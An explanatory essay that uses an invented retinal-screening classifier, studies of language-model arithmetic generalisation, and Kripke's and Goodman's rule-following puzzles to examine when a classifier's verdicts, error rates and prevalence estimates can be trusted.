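# When to accept a trained classifier's category judgements as reliable

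## What it means to accept a classifier's judgement

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph of a skin mark "benign" or "suspicious". Developers give a training procedure a finite set of examples labelled with their correct categories, and the procedure adjusts the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. Nobody writes out the rule the model follows. The trained model then classifies new inputs and gets some of them wrong. Anyone who relies on a classifier therefore needs some account of when to accept its output as true without checking it. Engineers and medical regulators have worked on this question, and philosophers have approached it rather differently.

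### From training to use

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness, but its early stages cause no symptoms. Clinics therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to decide who should see an eye specialist. In our invented example, a clinic uses a classifier to make this decision. The classifier's verdict on a photograph (the category it assigns) is either "refer" or "do not refer".

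The developers began with a large set of photographs from one group of hospitals, all of which use the same model of camera. Eye specialists labelled each photograph with its correct category. The developers then split the photographs into three parts. They used the largest, the training set, to repeatedly adjust the model's numerical weights so that its judgements came closer to the labels. They used a smaller part, the tuning set, to help choose among several candidate models, and then locked the chosen one. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, defines a "locked" model in its glossary as one that returns the same output whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. After locking the model, the developers used the remaining photographs, the test set, for the first time and counted how often the model's judgements matched the labels. They were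 satisfied with the result, and clinics now use the classifier on patients whose photographs have no labels.

Developers keep the test set apart because a classifier's agreement with its training examples is weak evidence that it will judge other cases correctly. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, gives an extreme example. A deep neural network (the kind of model behind most current image classifiers) trained on pure noise will fit its training sample very closely and then fail on every later sample. Developers who pick a model and estimate its accuracy from the same examples tend to overestimate it. If they never look at the test set while choosing, the model's success rate on that set is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on further cases of the same sort. Strictly, this works only once, because a developer who dislikes the result, adjusts the model and tests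 again on the same photographs has begun to train on the test set. Setting photographs aside for testing also means that developers can't use them to build a better model.

### The classifier, the verdict and the total

To accept something here means to rely on it as true without first checking it against an independent standard, such as the specialist's own examination. Different people need to accept different things about the retinal classifier.

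The director of a chain of clinics has to decide whether the classifier's verdicts may guide referrals in her clinics. If she accepts them, she accepts a claim about how often they are right over some range of patients. That average is of little use to a patient who has just read "refer" on a screen, because he wants to know whether this one verdict is right and his own eye is damaged. The regional health ministry wants to know how many people with diabetes need to see a specialist, so that it can hire enough specialists, and is less concerned with which people they are.

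A good answer to the director does not settle the other two questions, as the arithmetic of error rates shows.

### Error rates and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier marks "refer". Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the classifier marks "do not refer". IDx-DR, which in April 2018 became the first device the FDA cleared to detect retinopathy autonomously, reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial of 900 people at ten primary-care sites, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. Suppose the invented classifier reaches 95% on both.

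Both rates give the chance of a verdict given the patient's true condition. A patient whose verdict is "refer" needs the reverse, the chance of the condition given the verdict. People often confuse the two. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that is positive in about 86% of men who have the disease. This does not mean that a man with a positive result almost certainly has cancer, though it may seem to.

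What the patient needs is the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that a "refer" verdict is correct. It depends on a third quantity, prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the disease in the first place:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top line is the share of all patients who have the disease and receive "refer". The bottom line adds the false alarms. For 10,000 patients and a classifier at 95% and 95%, the counts come out like this:

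| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| of whom "refer" | 950 | 95 |
| Patients without the disease | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| of whom "refer" | 450 | 495 |
| All "refer" verdicts | 1,400 | 590 |
| Share of "refer" verdicts that are correct | about 68% | about 16% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. At the 1% prevalence in the right-hand column, there are so many healthy patients that a 5% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct referrals. Catching every diseased eye would raise the PPV there only from 16% to 17%, whereas raising specificity to 99% would bring it to 49%. "Do not refer" verdicts are very reliable in that population, with 5 wrong out of 9,410. The overall proportion of correct verdicts is a poor guide, because it is 95% in both columns and a rule that never referred anyone would score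 99% at 1% prevalence.

A hospital in Lodi, in northern Italy, provides a real case close to the right-hand column. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of a commercial classifier, with its fixed factory settings, with an ophthalmologist's grading of the same photographs. The study excluded people already diagnosed with retinopathy, because they were under specialist care, so the disease was rare among the rest. Of 1,051 patients, 25 (2.4%) had retinopathy severe enough to need a specialist. The classifier flagged all 25, along with 246 others. Its PPV for disease that needed referral was therefore 9.2%. Its sensitivity was 100%, but 25 cases are few, and the 95% confidence interval extends down to 86.3%.

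Whether 9.2% is bad depends on what accepting a verdict commits someone to. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* stresses that autonomous screening of this kind selects patients for a specialist to examine and does not deliver a final diagnosis. A clinic can sensibly act on a "refer" verdict that is probably wrong, because the patient then gets a second look, but the patient would be wrong to believe the verdict. The director may well accept the classifier while the patient withholds belief from its verdict, without either being inconsistent.

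If the ministry estimates prevalence by counting "refer" verdicts, it gets 14% when the true figure is 10%, and 5.9% when the true figure is 1%, which is nearly six times too high. The raw count is fine if the ministry only wants to know how many people will go to specialists. *Learning to Quantify* (Esuli, Fabris and colleagues, 2023) calls this procedure "classify and count" and reports that it usually gives biased estimates of how common a category is. The bias vanishes when false alarms and missed cases are equal in number. For the invented classifier, this happens at a prevalence of 50%, where the total is right, apart from chance variation, and can be accepted even though one verdict in twenty is wrong.

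The size of the bias varies a good deal in practice. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Chinese programme whose classifier labelled 24.4% of 40,665 participants as having referable retinopathy, with a sensitivity of 83.3% and a specificity of 92.5%. If those error rates held for the same people, the true share would be about 22.3%, a difference that a planner could probably accept. False alarms did not dominate the positive results because the disease was common there.

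Sorting single inputs and estimating totals also rest on different assumptions, according to *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025). A method for sorting single inputs normally assumes that categories occur in the same proportions in new cases as in the training examples. A method for estimating totals has to assume that these proportions vary from one batch to the next, since otherwise there would be nothing to estimate.

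### Why a test result carries over

All of the calculations above took the 95% figures from the test and applied them to new patients. What licenses that step?

We can picture every photograph that the original group of hospitals might take, each with its correct label, in a vast urn that holds many photographs of common kinds and few of rare kinds. Statisticians would call the make-up of this urn a probability distribution. The test set is a random handful from the urn. If the handful is large, the classifier's success rate on it will probably be close to its success rate on the whole urn, and a misleading handful becomes less likely as the handful grows. Grote and colleagues caution that this guarantee applies to the procedure before anyone draws the sample. Once the developers have a particular test set, it may be an unlucky one, and they cannot tell from the classifier's score on it.

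If next month's patients are a random sample from the same population as the test patients, the test result applies to them too. If they come from a different population, such as a clinic that uses another camera or sees younger patients, there is no mathematical guarantee that it does. The classifier may still do well, but the test score alone is no longer a reason to expect it.

Textbooks sometimes understate this problem by presenting sensitivity and specificity as properties of the test itself. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats both as stable for practical purposes, but says that features of a study or its population can shift them indirectly. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* is stricter, saying that the two rates stay the same when prevalence changes provided that the reference standard (the procedure that settles the correct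 label) is the same and the settings and populations are similar.

The Lodi figures show how much that proviso matters. The classifier there flagged all 25 patients with moderate retinopathy but only 85 of the 160 with mild retinopathy, so its sensitivity for retinopathy of any grade was 110 out of 185, or 59.5%. If it performed the same on each grade at a clinic where half of the affected patients had moderate disease, its sensitivity for any retinopathy would be about 77%. Sensitivity is an average over the affected patients tested, so it changes with the mix of grades. Vassallo and colleagues also found lower specificity in patients under 65 and in those with type 1 diabetes, so specificity depends on the mix of patients too.

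The mathematics of machine learning, in its simplest form, assumes that the data and the new cases come from the same unknown distribution. Harman, Kulkarni and colleagues (2009), in *Abstracta Special Issue III*, debated how much philosophers could learn about induction from this mathematics. Glenn Shafer, a contributor to the debate, doubted that many real applications satisfy the assumption, and cited a 1703 exchange between Jacob Bernoulli and Leibniz in support. Bernoulli had written that past records of deaths could yield probabilities for future ones. Leibniz answered that "new diseases attack mankind" and that no number of observed deaths limits how things may vary later.

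Shafer's more practical complaint was that statistical tests generally showed that the order of the cases mattered in the data sets researchers used to compare their methods. Researchers usually dealt with this by shuffling the cases before comparing methods. Shuffling makes the test cases resemble the training cases, but it doesn't make next year's patients resemble either group.

### Two difficulties and one proposal

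What justifies the belief that new cases come from the same population as earlier ones? *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) raises this question about language models, drawing on an argument that Saul Kripke published in 1982 as a reading of Wittgenstein. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that a person who says "plus" has always meant addition rather than some odd function that agrees with addition on every sum the person has done. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out several objections to the natural reply that the person's dispositions settle it, and two of them apply to classifiers with little change.

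One difficulty, the finitude problem, is that the training set is finite and fixed, and many categories fit it equally well but disagree about cases outside it. Every photograph in the invented training set came from one model of camera. The labels therefore fit both "damaged retina" and "damaged retina if the picture is from this camera, and any retina at all if it is from another", and the examples give no reason to prefer the sensible category.

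The other is the error problem. The verdicts a classifier is disposed to give cannot by themselves show which category it has learnt, because they include its mistakes. If the classifier regularly answers "refer" when there is dust on the lens, then the category that perfectly matches its behaviour is "damaged retina or dusty lens", and by that standard its verdicts on the dusty photographs are correct. To call them mistakes, we need some other way to say which verdicts are correct.

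One proposal is meant to deal with both problems by stating the conditions under which the classifier works normally, for example a sharp photograph, a clean lens, a camera of the original model and an adult patient with diabetes. Cases outside those conditions are then excluded from the claim of reliability, so there is no need to settle what finite training implies for them. Verdicts given when the conditions fail count as malfunctions, so the dusty photographs no longer help to define the category. Engineers find this natural because they write down such conditions for most of the equipment they build. Philosophers who defend dispositions argue similarly that the speaker would give the true sum under optimal conditions.

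Kripke's sceptic objects to the appeal to "optimal" conditions. If "optimal" means conditions under which the speaker carries out an intention to add, the account assumes what is in dispute. If it means something purely physical, such as a brain with enough extra matter to handle enormous numbers, nobody knows what the speaker would then say. An account of a classifier would be similarly circular if it called conditions normal whenever the classifier's verdicts were right. A list of conditions that mentions lenses and cameras avoids that circularity, but it doesn't account for every error, because the invented classifier also gets one verdict in twenty wrong on good photographs, when nothing is wrong with the conditions.

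## Which category a finite training set teaches

Whether a list of operating conditions can answer the finitude problem depends on what the problem is. Kripke's own example concerns addition, and only some of it carries over to classifiers.

### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. (She has done only finitely many sums, so some such limit exists for her, and 57 is just a convenient choice.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. Kripke's sceptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

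x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. The sceptic says that if she wants to go on using "plus" as she used it before, she should answer 5.

Kripke agrees that this suggestion is crazy. But it isn't logically impossible, so if it is false, some fact about her ought to make it false. Her past answers don't, because they fit both functions. She might reply that she learnt a general method rather than a list of answers: to add two numbers, count out two heaps, push them together and count the lot. But she has counted only finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can give "count" an equally odd reading for large ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic grants her perfect recall and access to every relevant fact about her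 mind and behaviour. If she still can't find the deciding fact, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one and that she meant nothing definite by "plus". The same argument then applies to what she means today, and to every other word.

Kripke himself found that conclusion intolerable, and philosophers disagree about where his argument fails. Its first step is less disputed. In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian (1989) calls it indisputable that actual past use of a word does not fix its meaning. He says the controversy is over Kripke's further claim that dispositions, meaning how the woman would answer if asked, do not fix it either.

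### The same argument for retinas

For the retinal classifier, the training labels play the part of the past sums. The developers want it to learn the category "damaged". Here is a rival, which we can call "quamaged":

a photograph is quamaged if it is in the training set and shows a damaged retina, or if it is not in the training set at all

Every training label is correct for both categories, and for a great many others. If the clinic photographs 100 more retinas, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to sort them into two categories, and the training labels are consistent with all of them.

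"Quamaged" is easy to rule out, since a classifier that had learnt it would flag every healthy retina in the test set. But the training and test sets are finite, so the sceptic can redefine it to differ from "damaged" only on photographs in neither set. The camera-dependent category is more worrying, because no photograph from the original hospitals could rule it out.

Unlike Kripke's adder, who has no settled answer to a sum too long for her to finish, a locked classifier returns an output for any image of the right format, and anyone can find that output by running it. But the training labels don't settle which outputs are correct, and they aren't enough for the developers to predict the outputs on new kinds of photograph.

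### Hume, Goodman and Kripke

This problem differs from the problem of induction. David Hume asked what reason we have to expect the future to resemble the past. For the clinic, his question raises a doubt about retinas and cameras, because haemorrhages that looked dark red this year might look different next year.

Nelson Goodman's riddle arises even if we assume that past patterns will continue. His predicate "grue" applies to things examined before some time *t* if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. No emerald has to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined before *t* has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first examined from *t* onward. Assuming that the future will resemble the past doesn't help us choose between them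 unless we specify in which respect it will. The camera-dependent category has the same structure as grue, but depends on the camera instead of the date.

Kripke's sceptic, by contrast, could know exactly how every future retina will look and what the classifier will output for it, and he would still ask what makes "refer" the wrong output for a healthy retina. Kowalenko (2003), in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, quotes Kripke's remark that even an omniscient being with all the available facts would find none that separates plus from quus. Kowalenko argues that the two puzzles are nevertheless connected, because both resemble the problem of drawing a curve through a finite set of points when infinitely many curves pass through all of them. He therefore warns that some replies to Kripke rely on a distinction between natural properties and grue-like ones, and so assume a solution to Goodman's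 riddle.

When someone is deciding whether to rely on the classifier, Goodman's riddle is relevant to whether its success will extend to new cases, and Kripke's is relevant to what would count as success in those cases.

### No free lunch

Machine learning has its own theorem about finite examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not. A learner has tasted six kinds and must guess whether each of the other two is tasty.

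Four possibilities remain: both are tasty, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. Suppose the learner guesses "not tasty" for both. Its error rate on the untasted kinds is then 100%, 50%, 50% or 0%, which averages 50%. Any other pair of guesses gives the same four error rates in a different order. In general, there are 2ᵘ ways to label *u* unseen cases, and for each case exactly half of those labelings agree with the learner's guess. Averaged over all labelings, every learner therefore gets half of the unseen cases wrong. A learner that sees six bland bowls and predicts that the rest are tasty has the same average error rate as one that predicts they are bland.

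The No Free Lunch theorem considers only a classifier's performance on unseen cases. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, defends this restriction by arguing that people usually don't want to measure how well a classifier reproduces its training set.

The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on a choice to give every labeling the same weight, including the vast majority in which tastiness is scattered at random and unrelated to how a bowl looks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They draw a more modest lesson, that no procedure can draw conclusions from data without an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some ways of extending the examples over others. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), the theorem matters in practice only to the extent that a learner's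 bias fails to match the problems it meets, and a preference for simple labelings is enough where the true labelings are simple.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that it is circular to expect the world to suit the bias because such expectations have worked so far, since that argument is itself inductive. Sterkenburg and Grünwald avoid the circularity by defending a weaker claim. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a "model", which here means the set of rules the method may choose from. One can prove that such a method will do about as well as the best rule in the set without showing that induction works in general. A classifier's developers still have to defend their choice of set, using what they know about eyes and photographs.

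### How much a bias can settle

In some cases, the right bias lets a finite training set determine the category completely. A learner that adds column by column, as children do at school, and sees only the two digits in the current column and the carry can meet just 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 situations. If it handles all 200 correctly, it will add numbers of any length correctly, provided it has room to write them down. It cannot compute quus, because it cannot check how large the numbers are.

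He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, prove a general version of this. If a learner reads a quantity that grows with the input, such as a position or a count, then for any finite training set there is another learner that behaves identically on the whole set and differently on some longer input. If it reads only a fixed, finite set of features, then success up to some finite length guarantees success at every length its memory can hold. In their experiments, a machine trained on strings of up to five symbols could reverse a string of a million once it had a larger memory. Binary addition needed longer training examples. A machine trained on sums of up to ten symbols learnt a quus-like function, right on the sums it had met and increasingly wrong on longer ones. Machines trained on sums of up to twenty symbols added 99.2% to 100% of pairs of hundred-digit binary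 numbers exactly. The paper is a preprint, and He and Wu built the machine's memory by hand to suit the theory. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) takes a related approach, using symmetry to pick out one way of extending a function from short lists to long ones.

He and Wu present their theorem as an answer to Kripke's sceptic. The theorem shows that finite examples can determine what a suitably restricted learner will do, but not that what the learner does is what "plus" means. The designers could tell that they had picked a good restriction because they already knew how to add.

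The same gap exists for the retinal classifier, where it has practical consequences. Two learners with different biases can both fit all the training labels and still disagree about photographs from a second camera. Each has extended the examples according to its own bias, so neither has made a mistake by that standard. Whether either is wrong depends on what the specialists meant by "damaged" and on the state of the patient's eye.

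David Lewis thought that the world could narrow the choice, because some properties are more natural than others. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" than addition, and to that extent less eligible as a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two objections. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Crispin Wright observes that speakers know what they mean without inferring it from the simplest explanation of their past behaviour. Wright's objection does not apply to a classifier, which nobody credits with knowledge of its own meanings. But the category a classifier is meant to learn may not be the most natural one. Clinics often want to refer only patients with retinopathy above a certain grade, and clinicians drew that line to guide treatment. A learner biased towards the most natural boundary in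 the photographs might well put the line somewhere else.

### Addition beyond the trained length

Barman and colleagues turned Kripke's example into a set of tests for language models. They trained several small models on 50,000 sums with numbers of up to *n* digits, and then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted only if every digit was right. These are the results for ordinary text training:

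| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct up to that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| OPT-125M | 6 | 36.42% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |

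In this table, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen had not mastered even the short sums, although Barman and colleagues describe all the models as scoring near the maximum within the trained range. The other three models are better examples, because a developer who tested them only on numbers of the trained length would have been pleased with the results.

A better bias made the correct extension easier to find, as we would expect from the reply to the no-free-lunch theorem. When the researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B explicit information about which digits share a column, its accuracy at three or four extra digits rose from zero to 34.20%, even though that information contains no rule for carrying.

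In another test, ten models of up to 70 billion parameters had to form an abstract function and apply it. One problem describes a woman who gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model should produce the formula (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*, then use its own formula on a matching problem about a laboratory's ceramic blanks. Across 214 such pairs, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the second problem directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they used their own formulas. With 13-digit quantities, the scores with their own formulas fell to 43.5% and 30.4%, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct dropped from 59.3% to 2.3%. Much of that fall probably comes from the difficulty of arithmetic with very long numbers, since Qwen3-32B scored only 45.3% in a control where it solved the problem directly with the same large quantities already matched to their variables.

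The test closest to classification used 500 yes-or-no questions in geometry, such as whether three points lie on one line, with the rule stated in the question. The correct answer was "yes" for half of them. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% correctly but gave a sound derivation for only 17.6%. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered 80.0% correctly and gave a sound derivation for 69.0%. A correct answer therefore appears to be weak evidence that a model applied the rule. But a model that gives a faulty derivation may still have applied the rule, because the steps it writes down may not be the ones that produce its answer. When the researchers gave Qwen3-32B a digit-by-digit procedure for addition, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own written steps.

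Barman and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out examples, or on a few chosen departures from the training data, is not enough evidence that a model has learnt a rule. The experiments support that claim, but they show little about what language models in general can do, because the researchers used openly available models well below the current frontier, switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning and allowed no calculators.

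### Slips and the long run

People also fail at long sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most numbers are too large for any human brain to handle, and that a person may die before she has grasped them. Nobody infers from this that she was never adding. Barman and colleagues reply that someone who knows the rule but makes slips or has a poor memory should get gradually worse, whereas their models' accuracy drops suddenly.

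A rough calculation helps to tell the two apart. If each digit carries the same small chance of a slip, a model that gets about 94% of sums right at up to 15 digits should still get roughly 90% right at 16 or 17. Llama-3.2-1B got 0.1%, which slips can't explain. Qwen3-32B's decline with the digit-by-digit procedure was much closer to what slips would produce. It scored 90% at five digits and 39% at 35, where a constant rate of slips alone would give about 48%. Even a sudden drop has more than one possible explanation, because a longer sum also requires the model to represent a longer number. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate that ability from the ability to add.

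"Learning in the limit" offers a more theoretical objection. Under this standard, a method succeeds if it eventually settles on the right rule, with no fixed limit on the number of examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* applies this to Goodman's emeralds. One method is to conjecture "all emeralds are green" and switch to the matching version of "grue" if a blue one turns up. If the only possibilities are "all emeralds are green" and the versions of "grue", this method eventually settles on the truth. Always conjecturing the next version of "grue" never does if all emeralds are green. This gives a reason to prefer "green" without simply declaring "grue" illegitimate.

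The result depends on which possibilities are considered, and some other sets of possibilities favour "grue". The method also provides no way to tell when it has reached the truth. Barman and colleagues add that the whole approach assumes that words keep the same meaning as the examples accumulate, which is what Kripke's sceptic disputes. Learning in the limit vindicates methods that keep revising their conclusions, so it does not vindicate a locked classifier used in a clinic, which no longer updates.

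### Ordinary new cases

The director of the clinics needs the classifier's verdicts to be right often enough on the patients she sees, whether or not it has learnt the rule for "damaged". The finitude problem is much less of a threat to that accuracy than to learning the rule.

If a classifier has learnt a category that differs from "damaged" on 1% of the photographs in the urn, the chance that 1,000 randomly drawn test photographs reveal no difference is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. That chance is the same whichever photographs make up the 1% and however strange the category is. If the two categories differ on only one photograph in 10,000, the same test will miss the difference about 90% of the time, but such a small difference will rarely matter to the director. If they differ only on photographs from another camera, the test will always miss the difference, because the urn contains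 none of those photographs.

The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't overturn this. Under nearly all of the labelings it averages over, any classifier would score close to 50% on a large random test. A score of 95% on 1,000 photographs would be extremely unlikely under those labelings, so anyone who thought beforehand that there was even a small chance the world was more orderly should now strongly favour that view.

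The fact that the training set is finite gives the director no reason to distrust the classifier's verdicts on photographs from the same population as those the developers tested. But it does mean the director cannot infer that the classifier has learnt what damage is and will therefore recognise it anywhere.

Even at the original hospitals, nobody can draw a random sample from next month's photographs. Next month's patients all come after some date *t*, like Goodman's unexamined emeralds, so the developers can rely only on what they know about causes. A new sensor changes the colours in the picture, and the classifier's output depends on those colours, but nobody knows of any way in which the date alone changes how a haemorrhage looks. This causal knowledge could be mistaken, and it doesn't come from the training labels, but it is a decent reason to rely on the classifier for next month's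 patients at the original hospitals.

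## Whether normal conditions can tell an error from a different category

The error problem is clearest in the simplest account of what a system's verdicts mean, which identifies the category with whatever the system is disposed to apply it to:

a photograph belongs to the category "refer" if and only if the classifier would answer "refer" to it

By this definition, any classifier, however badly trained, scores 100% on every possible set of photographs. In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian calls a crude theory of this kind hopeless because it assigns the wrong category and makes error impossible by definition.

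### Horses, and cows at night

In Boghossian's example, a speaker means *horse* by "horse" but would apply the word to a horsey-looking cow on a dark enough night. The crude theory implies that the word means "horse or cow".

The puzzle is harder with an electronic detector, because nobody can ask it what it meant. Suppose it lights up for horses at any hour but for cows only at night. It may be a horse detector that fails in the dark, or a working detector of "horse, or cow at night". If ten horses and ten cows walk past after sunset, it makes ten mistakes under the first description and none under the second. With the retinal classifier, photographs from a second camera would at least show how it classifies them. Here, more sightings of cows wouldn't help, because both descriptions already agree on when the detector would light up.

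Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem because the crude theory produces categories with an "or" in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the case of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. If "cat" stands for whatever causes the thought of a cat, then the category is really "cat or crumpled paper", and the person has made no mistake. The problem also covers thoughts that involve no error, as when a conversation about a dog reminds a man of his childhood cat. A classifier that responds only to the picture it is given raises only the part about error.

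### Normal conditions and the charge of circularity

According to Yamada's *Rule Following* (2010), the typical reply to this problem is to appeal to "normal" conditions. The cow that sets off the detector at midnight would not set it off at noon. If noon is normal and midnight isn't, the cow falls outside the category and the midnight signal is an error.

But the choice of noon as the normal condition needs a justification. If we take midnight as normal instead, the device becomes a detector of horses and cows that fails to detect cows by day. Berg (2025) discusses the same difficulty for people in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* and credits it to Guardo. A woman might answer 125 to 68 + 57 when sober and something else when drunk. Anyone who says that her sober answers determine what she means has to explain why they count more than her drunk ones.

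It is circular to count sobriety as a normal condition for doing sums on the grounds that sober people get them right. To identify the normal conditions, we would need to know which judgements are correct, and for that we would already need to know which category is being applied.

Appealing to "ideal" conditions doesn't help either because, as Kripke's sceptic objected, they yield the true sum only from someone who already intends to add. Berg points out that the objection doesn't depend on intentions in particular. Any account that identifies the good conditions by their good results assumes a standard of correctness instead of explaining one.

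In Boghossian's more formal version of the demand, a defender of dispositions must find a property M that a disposition has if and only if it is a disposition to use the word correctly, and must describe M without mentioning meaning, truth or belief. M must be necessary as well as sufficient, because otherwise we would know some things that belong to the category without knowing whether we had them all. Boghossian doubts that anyone can write such a description, partly because background beliefs affect what people think they see. A man in perfect light may take a distant horse for a cow because he has the wrong idea of what cows look like. Conditions about light and distance do not exclude him, and a condition that he have no misleading beliefs would mention belief and error, which the description has to avoid. Associations that a classifier learned in training can have a similar effect.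 If most of the diseased eyes in the training set belonged to old people, signs of age might make the classifier more likely to answer "refer", even on a sharp photograph.

Idealising can still be legitimate. Boghossian borrows Fodor's example of the ideal gas laws, which physicists accept without knowing everything else that would be true if ideal gases existed. But idealisation needs limits. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, yet nobody credits tortoises with that ability. Kowalenko makes the more general point that any claim about a disposition comes out true under the right ideal conditions. For example, the retinal classifier would be infallible if it had better weights.

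Yamada thinks the demand rests on a mistake. A woman following the rule "take a pill every six hours" may take one every five because her watch runs fast. She is disposed to act when it *seems* to her that six hours have passed, so her disposition explains her error without being a disposition to conform to the rule. Yamada admits that this simple version is inadequate. A classifier's developers could likewise say that it answers "refer" whenever some inner stage registers damage, and that this stage is sometimes wrong. They would then have to explain why the stage registers damage rather than "damage or dust".

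### Interference from inside

C. B. Martin and John Heil tried to explain errors without listing normal conditions. A disposition can be present without showing. If steel plates drop around a fireplace and contain the fire, the fire is still disposed to burn the house down, but the plates mask the disposition. On their view, someone who makes a mistake in a sum when a door bangs still has the disposition to add, but the noise interfered with it.

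Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reply that this works only when the interference comes from outside. In their example, Joon cannot digest lactose, so he mixes the enzyme lactase into his milk and feels fine. He is still lactose intolerant, but the enzyme masks it. Jim's body makes its own lactase, so he is not lactose intolerant, and it would be wrong to describe him as intolerant with a built-in antidote. By the same reasoning, someone who forgets to carry when adding, even in a silent room with plenty of coffee and paper, has no pure disposition to add that his forgetfulness masks.

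This objection applies to the retinal classifier. Dust comes from outside the classifier, so a defender could treat it as masking a sound disposition to detect damage. But the errors on good photographs come from the weights. If the weights make the classifier flag a certain kind of harmless scar every time, then, on Handfield and Bird's argument, it has a disposition to flag both damage and that kind of scar, and no separate disposition to flag only damage.

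Schlosser (2010), in *The metaphysics of rule-following*, defends Martin and Heil by arguing that inner interference is usually occasional and partial. John answers 115 to 68 + 57 because he forgets to carry the 1. He carries out the rest of the procedure correctly, so his disposition to add partly shows itself, and we can locate the failure in one step. This account is plausible for John but fits a locked classifier less well, because the same photograph produces the same wrong verdict every time, and because training doesn't supply a list of steps that we could search for the one that failed.

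### Kripke on machines

Kripke considered machines because someone might try to answer the sceptic by building an adding machine and declaring that "plus" means the function it computes. He objected that a wire can melt or a gear can slip, and the machine then gives the wrong number. Its physical makeup alone doesn't make this a malfunction, since another designer might have intended the wire to melt at that point, in which case the machine would be working as intended. According to Kripke, whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on the program its designer meant it to run. Once we know that program, we no longer need the machine to find out which function the designer had in mind.

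A trained classifier involves two programs. One is the code that multiplies the pixel values by the weights. This code usually runs without a fault even when the classifier calls a healthy retina damaged. The other is the rule the developers wanted, which is to answer "refer" when the retina is damaged. They never wrote this rule in a form that a computer could run, but it is what makes the wrong verdict an error. Kripke's remarks therefore fit classifiers well, but they can't answer his sceptic, whose doubt about what anybody means also applies to what a designer intends.

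### The learning period and the history of use

Several philosophers have tried to specify normal conditions without mentioning anyone's intentions. Fred Dretske used the conditions in which the system learnt. In his strict sense, a state indicates damage only if the probability of damage, given that state, is one. A state comes to *represent* damage when, through learning, it gains a role in controlling behaviour because it indicates damage. Errors become possible later, when the system leaves the circumstances in which it learnt.

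In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner sets out a dilemma for this view. If learning requires a perfect correlation, it hardly ever happens, because learners make mistakes while they learn. If an imperfect correlation is enough, too many things qualify. The state that makes a bird snap at a fly correlates to some degree with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, and reward alone doesn't determine which of these the state represents.

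A locked classifier's learning period has a definite end. But if the classifier made a few mistakes on its training photographs, "refer" never strictly indicated damage. If it matched every training label, "refer" correlated perfectly with damage, but also with the camera-dependent category and with "labelled as damaged by the specialists", which is a different category if the specialists sometimes made mistakes.

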